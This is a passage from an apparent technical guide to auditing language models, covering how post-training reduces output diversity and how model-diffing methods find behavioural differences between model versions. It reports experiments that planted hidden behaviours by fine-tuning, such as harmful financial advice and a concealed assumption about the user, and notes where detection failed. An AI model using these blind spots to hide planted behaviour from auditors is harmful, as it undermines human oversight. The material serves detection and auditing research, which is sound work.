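Suppose two of four answers about a café are "always very quiet" and the other two are "crowds never leave". If the embedding model treats the two descriptions as unrelated, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. The table compares this case with four identical answers and with four unrelated answers that share no words. EAD is calculated there on single words.

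| Measure | Four identical | Two identical pairs | Four unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Embedding distance | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Vendi score | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The contradiction score is highest for the two pairs because a quiet café can't also be crowded.

Real answers to the same prompt are never this unrelated, so the Vendi score is not a literal count of ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers expressing different ideas in reply to the same prompt typically have a cosine of about 0.7. If the two café descriptions had that cosine, the Vendi score would be 1.5 instead of 2. Sixteen answers that each expressed a different idea would score only 3.9 if every pair had a cosine of 0.7. The cosines depend on the embedding model, and Karouzos and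 colleagues used a different one, but the same caution applies to their figures. A fall in the Vendi score is more informative than its absolute value.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Karouzos and colleagues applied all four measures to repeated answers to each prompt, then averaged the results over prompts. An auditor can also measure variety across prompts by taking one answer to each of many prompts and comparing the answers.

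A model can lose variety within prompts without losing it across prompts, and vice versa. If it always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but a different answer to each prompt, it has lost all its variety within prompts and may have kept its variety across them. Another model might rotate through the same sixteen plots whether someone asks for a story about the sea, a school or a war. Sixteen of its answers to a single prompt would look varied, and only a comparison across prompts would reveal the repetition.

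An early study of post-training, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), found that RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity, according to Karouzos and colleagues. It also found that models trained with RLHF gave less varied output than models given only supervised fine-tuning, as *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. This suggested that the loss comes from learning from human judgements, but more recent evidence shows that the loss can occur before that stage.

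### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 has three lines of post-training that start from the same base model. The Think line, described earlier, produces models that reason in writing before they answer. The Instruct line uses the same kinds of tuning, but its models answer without writing out their reasoning first. In the RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

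Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three stages of Think, three stages of Instruct and six RL-Zero models with different rewards. Their 15 tasks included writing summaries, programs and stories, solving maths problems and answering questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, usually for about 500 prompts per task, and removed any written reasoning before measuring variety.

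The table shows how much the embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with similar amounts of variety, but they lost it at different stages. Think lost almost all of it in SFT, before any training on preference data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which came from only two other models. A model trained to imitate a narrow range of answers will produce a narrow range itself. The examples for Instruct came from more sources, and its largest loss relative to Think was in DPO, where Instruct lost 23% and Think lost 4%. The researchers believe DPO reduced Think's variety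 so little because little remained after SFT.

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the copy of Think that had just finished SFT and had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT therefore raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Training on broader examples can apparently restore some of the variety that training on narrow ones removed. Training the base model on the same broader examples may have a different effect, and the study has no copy of Instruct trained that way.

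The changes at each stage also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On grade-school maths problems, Instruct lost 39% of the base model's variety in SFT, regained 21% in DPO and lost another 37% in reinforcement learning. On a task that involved predicting what a program does, it lost 9% in SFT and 63% in DPO. An auditor who tested a single task could easily attribute the loss of variety to the wrong stage.

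The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the variety, but they had also improved much less. On the grade-school maths problems, their first answer was right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept their variety because they still behaved like the base model in many ways, rather than because reinforcement learning preserves variety better than the other methods.

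Reinforcement learning can considerably narrow the range of answers a model gives. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers that models gave to problems with checkable solutions. Reinforcement learning reduced the number, even on questions the model had not yet answered correctly. The paper suggests that a model learns to concentrate on one answer for questions it can solve, and that this tendency carries over to questions it can't.

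### More varied words, more similar stories

On the story-writing task, the embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, while EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An auditor who measured only wording would have concluded that the stories had become more than three times as varied.

Word-level measures miss this kind of narrowing because they treat different words as different content. Consider these two openings:

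- "The old keeper lit his lamp as the storm came in."
- "Rain swept over the bay while an ageing warden kindled her light."

They have almost no words in common, so EAD would be high, but they begin the same story. A tuned model with a large vocabulary can produce many such paraphrases.

The rise in EAD may also have little to do with differences between stories. EAD pools all sixteen answers, so an answer that keeps repeating its own phrases lowers the score. Base models often repeat themselves, especially at low temperatures. When Karouzos and colleagues raised the base model's temperature from 0.6 to the recommended 1.0, its EAD on this task rose from 0.23 to 0.36. Some of the apparent gain in vocabulary therefore comes from running the base model at too low a temperature. The low temperature doesn't explain the loss of variety in meaning, since the base model's embedding distance was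 also higher at 1.0, reaching 0.59.

The two measures sometimes moved in the same direction. On the grade-school maths problems, Think's EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32 and its embedding distance fell from 0.17 to 0.05.

On stories, the contradiction score barely moved, from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for Think. This is weak evidence of variety, because two versions of the lighthouse story contradict each other if the keeper is a man in one and a woman in the other. The measure is more useful for questions about contested values. On those, the embedding distance between Think's answers fell by 78%, but their contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, while Instruct's fell to 0.95. Think's answers had become much more alike in content and phrasing but still disagreed with one another about as often as before. The researchers could not tell whether this was a real range of views or just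 inconsistency.

No single score would have revealed all of this. An auditor should at least measure how similar the answers are in both wording and meaning, then read some of them.

### Lost variety and lost mistakes

Some of the variety that tuning removes has no value. Suppose a base model answers the same sum sixteen times, giving the correct answer eight times and eight different wrong answers the other times. If the tuned model is right all sixteen times, its answers are much less varied, but only the wrong answers have been lost.

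To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured embedding distance first among all sixteen answers, then among only the correct ones. If the loss of diversity comes only from making fewer mistakes, the distance among correct answers should stay the same. A drop in that distance would mean the model has narrowed in a way that the removal of errors can't explain.

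The result depended on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83.4% of the loss of variety remained among correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% on three sets of maths problems. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. So the claim that variety fell only because there were fewer wrong answers is roughly true for HumanEval and mostly false for IFEval.

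These percentages are rougher than they look. Dividing the average falls published for the final Think model gives about 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP. The order of the tasks is the same either way, but the exact shares evidently depend on the calculation. The correct answers also come from different sets of problems. A base model rarely gets two correct answers to a hard problem, so its score comes mainly from the easy ones.

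The choice of embedding also matters. On MBPP, a general-purpose embedding may place two programs close together even when they work in quite different ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also broke each correct program into its grammatical parts and measured how many parts each pair of programs shared. This structural distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think, so Think's correct programs were more alike in structure.

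One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on programming, shows why it is useful to look at correct answers separately. It solved about two-thirds of the HumanEval problems, far more than most of the other RL-Zero models. Its correct answers were more alike than the base model's, with an embedding distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12. The overall distance did not show this because the model's mistakes kept it high, at 0.44 compared with 0.41 for the base model.

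People often improve a model's accuracy by voting, which means sampling it many times and taking the most common answer. This helps less when the model's correct answers are less varied. Two models were both right about 49% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model trained on maths had about twice as much variety among its correct answers as Think with its written reasoning suppressed. Voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and Think's by 7. On the grade-school maths problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

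This method can't settle the objection for stories or questions about values, because those have no correct answers to select. An auditor could instead keep only the answers a judge rates highly. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula and colleagues, 2025) did something similar, and Karouzos and colleagues cite it for the finding that preference-tuned models retain more variety among high-quality outputs. But if judges tend to prefer a particular kind of answer, selecting by their ratings will remove some of the variety the auditor wants to measure.

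### How far the Olmo 3 results reach

The study covers one family of models at one size, so the same stages could have different effects in other models. It also doesn't fully separate the effects of data and method, because Think and Instruct differed in their SFT examples, DPO preference pairs and starting points. The order of losses fits the explanation that narrow data cause early narrowing, but a direct test would require training copies of the same base model with the same method on broad and narrow sets of examples.

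Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, which had only a small effect on the results. The base model's average embedding distance was 0.32 at that temperature and 0.37 at the model's recommended settings, a difference too small to explain a loss of 62%.

For six of the fifteen benchmarks, between 7% and 30% of the test text matched passages in at least one of the post-training datasets. A model that has memorised an answer will tend to repeat it, which would look like narrowing. But the researchers found the same pattern on the nine benchmarks with little overlap, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

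They also tested whether Think's answers were alike only because it reasoned before answering. They put an empty block of reasoning at the start of each reply, so the model had to answer directly. They report that this did not restore variety, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights. Their figures support this on twelve of the tasks, but not on the three summarisation tasks. The embedding distance for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it roughly doubled on the other two tasks. The summaries were also much worse, so some of the regained variety was probably error. Still, for summaries at least, variety depended heavily on how the model generated its answer.

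### Progressive conditional surprise

The embedding measures depend on a model trained to judge similarity, which may miss patterns a reader would notice. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose using an ordinary base model instead. Given nine answers from the model under test, a base model will predict a tenth more accurately if that answer follows the same pattern.

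The auditor gives the base model θ the prompt p and the answers r₁ to rₙ in sequence. The surprise at answer k, given all the earlier ones, is

aₖ = −log₂ θ(rₖ | r₁, …, rₖ₋₁, p)

divided by the length of the answer in bytes. The auditor repeats this with the answers in many random orders and averages the results. If the answers are repetitive, aₖ falls steeply as k rises. The last value, aₙ, is the surprise that remains after the base model has learned what it can from the other answers.

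Random characters would also stay surprising, so the score includes a coherence term. If h is the average surprise per byte when the base model reads each answer on its own, then

C = 2⁻ʰ and D = C × aₙ

Suppose the answers of two models each have a surprise of 1 bit per byte under a base model when scored on their own, so C is 0.5 for both. When the answers are scored after nine others, the surprise is 0.8 bits per byte for the first model and 0.3 for the second. Multiplying by C gives scores of 0.40 and 0.15.

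This method works with black-box access because the token probabilities it needs come from a base model that the auditor runs, not from the model under test. Its accuracy is less convincing. On sets of human-written answers labelled as more or less varied, it identified the label correctly up to 84.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for an embedding measure, and it did worse than that measure on all nine tasks of this kind. The researchers had also chosen its formula after seeing results from the benchmark. In a test on artificial answers, one base model gave scrambled text a higher score than coherent text (0.29 against 0.19) because it recognised the coherent patterns more readily.

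Khoriaty and colleagues then applied the fixed formula to four stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They drew ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and cut each prompt's answers to the same length. After they dropped prompts with very short answers, 150 prompts remained from a set of general requests and 39 from a set meant to elicit varied answers.

| Stage | General requests | Prompts for variety |
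|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score fell at every stage on both sets, and all three comparisons planned in advance were statistically significant. As in the Think line of Olmo 3, the largest fall came at SFT. This fall is also the hardest to interpret. The base model received plain prompts and the tuned models received theirs in the chat template, so the fall combines the effects of tuning and the template. The SFT and DPO models both used the template, so the smaller fall between them is cleaner evidence that a stage of training reduced variety.

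The answers were also at most 100 tokens long. Chat models often open their replies in standard ways, so comparing only the openings may make the complete answers seem more alike than they are.

### Templates and typical answers as causes

The earlier comparisons by Yun and colleagues and by Peeperkorn and colleagues showed that the chat template is only one cause of narrowing. The template plausibly has this effect because the tuning examples were wrapped in it, so its markers became a cue for the tuned style.

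Another explanation is that people who judge answers tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when a less typical answer is just as good. Khoriaty and colleagues predicted that DPO would reduce variety because of this typicality bias in preference data, an idea they take from Zhang and colleagues (2025).

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose judges reward each answer for its quality plus a bonus of α × ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave the answer before tuning. The usual objective in preference tuning rewards the model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour, with a parameter β that sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Among answers of equal quality, the new probability is therefore proportional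 to

p^(1 + α/β)

If three equally good answers had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% before tuning, their probabilities afterwards are about 78%, 20% and 2% when α equals β, and about 94%, 6% and 0.1% when α is three times β. The change has the same form as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the weights. When the penalty β is weak, even a slight preference α for typical answers can have a large effect.

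Typicality bias could explain the drops in diversity at DPO in OLMo 2 and in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, but neither study tested this. Other features of the preference data, such as how similar the preferred answers were, could also produce these drops. Typicality bias doesn't directly explain the large drop in diversity during SFT, where nobody chooses between answers. It might contribute indirectly if the models that wrote the SFT examples had been preference-tuned.

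### Similarity across many models

Narrowing is harder to notice if many models narrow in the same direction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them. They drew 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average cosine between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average cosine between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

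The study doesn't compare models before and after tuning, so it is evidence that answers are similar but not that they have become more so. Jiang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, tuning or something else. The similarity still matters when choosing reference samples. If an auditor finds that a tuned model's answers are as varied as those of another company's tuned model, both may have become less varied.

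It is also unclear how high a cosine of 0.8 is. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, had cosines of 0.1 to 0.2, though they describe this only as a guide to the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and often a format, so they will score far higher. For a more demanding comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used answers from 43 of the same models. They took pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

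Half of these pairs had a cosine above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8. The models therefore repeated themselves two to three times as often as this baseline predicts. The effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with random pairs implies. If four answers contain two ideas, each given twice, and the two ideas have a cosine of 0.7, the average over all pairs is 0.8.

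Labelling the ideas directly avoids this problem. When Jiang and colleagues plotted answers to a request for a metaphor about time, they saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 750 answers from 15 newer models and record every comparison. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In the older answers from the 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The plot correctly showed that most answers were alike, but its two main groups were misleading because there was one dominant idea and a long list of rare ones.

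Even these labels can overstate variety when an answer offers several metaphors. The formula behind the Vendi score, applied to the share of each metaphor, gave an effective number of 6.2 for the newer models. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of these came from five models. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9. An update that led a model to offer several metaphors would therefore make it seem more varied, even if its first choice was always a river.

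Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers, and human writers have also long compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing service, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Prompt wording also affects the result. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the voice of a poet known for startling imagery, or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, every embedding measure of variety within a model rose on average. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. An auditor should therefore test several wordings of each request and not assume that a higher embedding score means the answers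 contain more ideas.

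## Finding differences that nobody thought to test for

All of the methods so far require the auditor to decide in advance what kind of feature to measure. Word counts cover the whole vocabulary but nothing longer than a fixed phrase, a probe covers only the words that the auditor suspects, and a diversity score measures only how much answers vary. None of them would clearly show that a tuned model now restates every question before answering it, or gives one example where it used to give three.

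Model diffing is an automatic search for systematic differences in behaviour between two models. Two methods need only the models' answers. In the listing method, a language model reads pairs of answers and lists how they differ. In the reader method, a separate model reads all the answers, and software counts which concepts appear in that model's internal activity.

### Listing the differences between pairs of answers

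*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the listing method. The program shows OpenAI's GPT-4o five prompts at a time, with both models' answers, and asks it to list axes along which the answers differ, such as "formal" to "friendly". GPT-4o then condenses its lists into the axes that came up most often.

Because a language model can describe differences that aren't there, two cheaper models then judge a larger set of answers. For each pair and each axis, a judge gives 1 if the first model's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are equal or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge scores every pair twice, once in each order, and a score that changes with the order counts as 0.

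The program keeps an axis only if the judges agree about it more than chance would predict. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where pₒ is the share of pairs on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The cut-off is 0.2, so judges who would agree half the time by chance must agree on at least 60% of pairs. The axis must also separate the two models, with an average score at least 0.05 from zero. For example, if one model is friendlier in 30 of 100 pairs, the other is friendlier in 20, and the other 50 are ties, the average is 0.10.

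Next, the program trains a simple classifier to predict from these scores which model wrote which answer. It sends the pairs that the classifier got wrong back to GPT-4o to look for axes not yet on the list. When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier identified the model 68.7% of the time using ten axes from a single round, and 72.1% of the time using a ready-made list of ten common axes. With the axes discovered over three rounds, its accuracy rose to 80.3%.

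One of those axes was the use of personal pronouns. A word count confirmed that Llama used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the other models. But the judges agreed less about pronouns than about any other axis in the top ten, with a kappa of 0.32. If a proposed difference concerns words or punctuation, the auditor should count them instead of relying on a judge. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) does this for differences that human raters had noticed in rewritten abstracts. Em dashes became more frequent in 13 of 40 rewrites by GPT-5 and in none of the 40 by Llama 4 Maverick.

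Kempf and colleagues built a version of the listing method that works in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the two answers to each prompt and lists the differences.
2. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each difference into an embedding, and groups similar ones. The placeholder keeps "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" in the same group.
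3. Gemini summarises each group as a single hypothesis that a judge can test on new answers.
4. Software restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences in the group had named. If that majority is below 65%, it drops the group.

The last step removes a lot of noise, but it can also remove real changes. If tuning made answers to casual questions shorter and answers to programming questions longer, the two effects could cancel out, and the program would report neither.

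### Counting features in a separate reader model

The reader method comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They pass every answer through Llama 3.3 70B, which here only reads text and writes none. At each token, the reader's internal state is a list of numbers, x, that means little to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts it into a much longer list, a, in which nearly every entry is zero:

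a = σ(W x + b)

Here σ is a fixed function, and W and b are trained to make the reconstruction of x from a as accurate as possible. Only a few of a's entries can be active at once, so each tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, known as a feature. A language model labels each feature after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.

For each feature, the software calculates the share of each model's answers that activate it at least once, then ranks the features by the difference between the two shares. A language model relabels the top 200 and condenses them into a few hypotheses, which a judge checks against the answers.

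All of this internal activity comes from the reader model, so the compared models can be closed services that return only text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a different technique for finding features in the compared models' own activity, which requires their weights.

The researchers tested the reader method on known differences, using film descriptions of different genres and answers that one model had written in different tones. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The average rating was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For an "organised" tone, one of the top features concerned the transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

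The method also found a change that was probably unwanted. The developers of LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images, had tuned its language component from a text model called Vicuna-7B. LLaVA-Next's answers contained stray remarks with words such as "everybody" and "nobody" more often than Vicuna-7B's did, by 8.6 percentage points. For example, one otherwise polite refusal ended with "nobody likes a dirty talker".

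Kempf and colleagues gave the reader both the prompt and the answer, whereas the original method gave it only the answer. They added the prompt because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?". They counted only the features that were active during the answer.

### Frequency and accuracy

Both methods produce hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model B". To test one, a judge looks at n new pairs of answers without knowing which model the hypothesis favours. For each pair, the verdict J is 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the predicted model, −1 if it is stronger in the other, and 0 if the judge can't choose. Kempf and colleagues define

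frequency = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy in a single score, which amounts to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Behaviours with very different statistical support can get the same score. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always in the predicted model scores 0.10, and so does one that appears in every pair but matches the prediction only 55% of the time. With 500 pairs, the first is a split of 50 to 0, which chance would almost never produce. The second is a split of 275 to 225, with a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence if the auditor is testing forty hypotheses.

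### Three comparisons

Kempf and colleagues ran both methods on three pairs of models. They generated hypotheses from the answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested them on another 500 prompts. The table shows some of the results.

| Models compared | Method | Proposed difference | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tuned on risky financial advice | Listing | Tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
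| | Listing | Tuned model gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| | Reader | Tuned model gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often as an overconfident simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, tuned to assume a female user | Listing | Tuned model repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| | Reader | Tuned model writes repetitive or nonsensical text | 88.6% | 7.0% |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Listing | Preview version uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
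| | Reader | Preview version uses more pipe and hyphen characters, as in tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Both methods found that the tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful advice. One method's hypothesis applied to only 17 of 500 pairs (3.4%), but the judge picked the tuned model in all 17. VibeCheck's cut-off of 0.05 would have excluded this hypothesis, because its average score was 0.034. Frequency also depends on wording, because the reader method's broader description of much the same behaviour applied five times as often.

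Only the listing method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The reader method probably missed this because it records whether a feature appears in an answer, not how long the answer is. A change this large can also distort the reader method's other results, because longer answers are more likely to contain any given feature.

Neither method found Gemma-2-9B's hidden assumption that the user is female. Both instead reported side effects of the tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The tuning had worked, since the tuned model showed the assumption when the researchers asked it questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But the WildChat prompts produced almost no evidence of the assumption for the methods to find. Another model judged only 57 of the 1,000 prompts suitable for revealing it. The researchers drew 200 answers to each of those 57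 from both versions of the model. Fewer than 7% of either version's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the versions was not significant. A further 513 prompts, chosen as the most suitable from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found the increase in tables, which Google had not documented. The reader method also explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation, and a direct count showed that the share of answers with formatted equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. Many of the other hypotheses about Gemini were less reliable. Average accuracy was 63.4% for the listing method and 72.3% for the reader method, compared with more than 87% for both on the tuned Qwen and Gemma models. At 63% accuracy, a behaviour that appears in 50 pairs gives a split of about 32 to 18, which could easily be due to chance.

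The reader method is better suited to finding changes in particular tokens, such as markup or a recurring phrase. The listing method is better suited to finding changes in tone, length or factual accuracy, and its hypotheses were more abstract on average in each comparison. Filtering hypotheses by how interesting they seem can hide changes in verbal habits. Three language models rated each hypothesis for interest from 1 to 5, under instructions that penalised purely stylistic differences. They gave the increase in tables the lowest possible score, although an auditor might be looking for that kind of undocumented change.

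### Blind tests and planted personas

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) add a stricter statistical check to the listing approach. They group similar prompts, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second model receives the hypothesis and a single new answer, but isn't told which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other. They then compare the scores of the two models' answers with a significance test.

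The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for testing many hypotheses by limiting the expected share of false findings among those reported, here to 5%. With 50 hypotheses, it accepts the ten with the smallest p-values if the tenth is below 10/50 × 0.05, or 0.01. The Bonferroni correction would require each p-value to be below 0.001.

In a test with known answers, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They tried 36 personas, four times each, and at least one hypothesis described the persona every time. The test was fairly easy because they chose personas that show up in ordinary text and needed only one of about 35 hypotheses to match. Nearly all the prompt groups produced a hypothesis that passed the statistical test, but on average only 65% of the groups produced one that described the persona. The other hypotheses typically described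 related but less specific traits. A hypothesis that passes the statistical test therefore helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may be wrong.

The same program found an odd side effect in a version of Llama 3 8B whose weights the researchers had edited directly to change ten facts. One edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in reply to unrelated prompts, and described entertainers as political figures. A conventional benchmark of yes-or-no questions had shown almost no change.

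Results again depended on the prompts. For a Llama 2 model tuned to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values passed the test. With prompts that asked the model to complete factual sentences, about 10 of 50 passed, and these showed that the tuned model often left blanks or gave vague answers.

### When token probabilities are available

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same existing text. It represents each word by 768 numbers that describe its meaning in context, plus the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder trained on these numbers groups words that occur in similar contexts and show similar differences in probability. *BEHAVIORBOX* keeps a group if the median difference in probability is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than e (about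 2.7) times the other's. A language model then labels the groups, and the researchers correct or discard poor labels.

One study compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, among other pairs, on about 80 million words of text. Its method can find very specific contexts, such as "were" in "if you were", and it showed that tuned chat models were better at predicting certain features of dialogue. The ratio criterion could also reveal suppression of a rare word, since a fall in probability from 0.3% to 0.1% would meet it. But the method needs the probability of every word in a text that the auditor supplies, so it does not work with black-box access. It also measures how well a model predicts other people's writing, which may not reflect what the model writes itself.

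Kempf and colleagues also tried using probabilities, in this case for each token of an answer that one of the models had written. They looked for positions where the two versions of Gemini disagreed most, using

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two next-token distributions are, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the uncertainty favours places where each model is fairly sure of its choice but the choices differ. They then drew 20 continuations from each model at these positions. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around equations. In one answer about a faulty computer mouse, the stable version wrote nearly the same heading in 18 of 20 continuations, while the preview version's headings varied.

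### What diffing can miss

Accuracy and frequency describe only the differences a method proposes, so they don't show how many it missed. As a partial check, Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with differences that 200 people had noted between human and GPT-3.5 answers. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts and that it keeps strictly to the literal question. The researchers suspect that the GPT model proposing the differences has the same weaknesses.

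The reader method can find only concepts for which its SAE has a feature. The SAE that Jiang, Sun and colleagues used was built with 65,536 features, but only 61,521 had labels, possibly because its developer had removed many features related to harmful content. If so, the method may be weakest on the topics that refusal training is most likely to suppress.

Judges also make mistakes. In the Gemma study, two answers advised modest dress in Morocco, "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one assumed a female user. Because answers vary at random, some proposed differences will be noise. An auditor can estimate how many by running the whole procedure on two sets of answers from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this control in a test for shifts in behaviour after fine-tuning, and finds no difference between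 two samples of the same model.

These methods are especially likely to miss the loss of a rare word. If a model uses a word 20 times per million words, a thousand answers of 300 words will contain it about six times. If tuning removes the word, the listing method might report only a loss of detail, or form no group for the change at all. In the reader method, the share of answers with the corresponding feature would fall by at most 0.6 percentage points. The share for a feature that appears in half of all answers can easily differ by two points by chance, so the missing word would rank below common features. Word counts or a targeted probe would be much more likely to find the change.

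Most tests of these tools on known differences used broad differences, such as genres, tones, personas and harmful advice. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a harder test, which planted topic differences in summaries of US congressional bills, where the relevant categories can be rare. None of these tests planted a change in a single word, so they don't show how large such a change must be before diffing detects it. An auditor could find out by lowering one word's score by a known amount in an open model, as when calibrating a probe, and running both methods on the model's answers.

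## Telling a change in decoding from a change in the model

The methods described so far can show that a service uses a word less than it did last month, but the model's weights may be unchanged. The provider may have lowered the temperature, started watermarking the text, or put a filter between the model and the user. Each of these alters the output in its own way, and an auditor can often distinguish them from tuning by comparing outputs in several contexts.

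### What each setting does to the probabilities

Temperature acts on the ratios between probabilities. When one token's probability is divided by another's, the sum in the temperature formula cancels, which leaves

P(i) / P(j) = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T) = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/T)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities at T = 1. Every ratio goes to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, a ratio of 2 becomes 4 and a ratio of 600 becomes 360,000.

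Suppose a sentence about a café can continue with only four words. The table shows their probabilities under three different settings.

| Word | Unaltered (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Bias of −3 on "small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 60% | 78.3% | 66.7% | 83.9% |
| small | 30% | 19.6% | 33.3% | 2.1% |
| sunny | 9.9% | 2.1% | 0 | 13.8% |
| hushed | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0 | 0.14% |

At the lower temperature, "hushed" falls from one draw in 1,000 to about one in 460,000. Unlikely words also become rarer in every other context, while the most likely word in each context becomes more common, as "quiet" does here.

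Truncation sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling (also called nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then multiplies the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios don't change and "quiet" is still twice as likely as "small".

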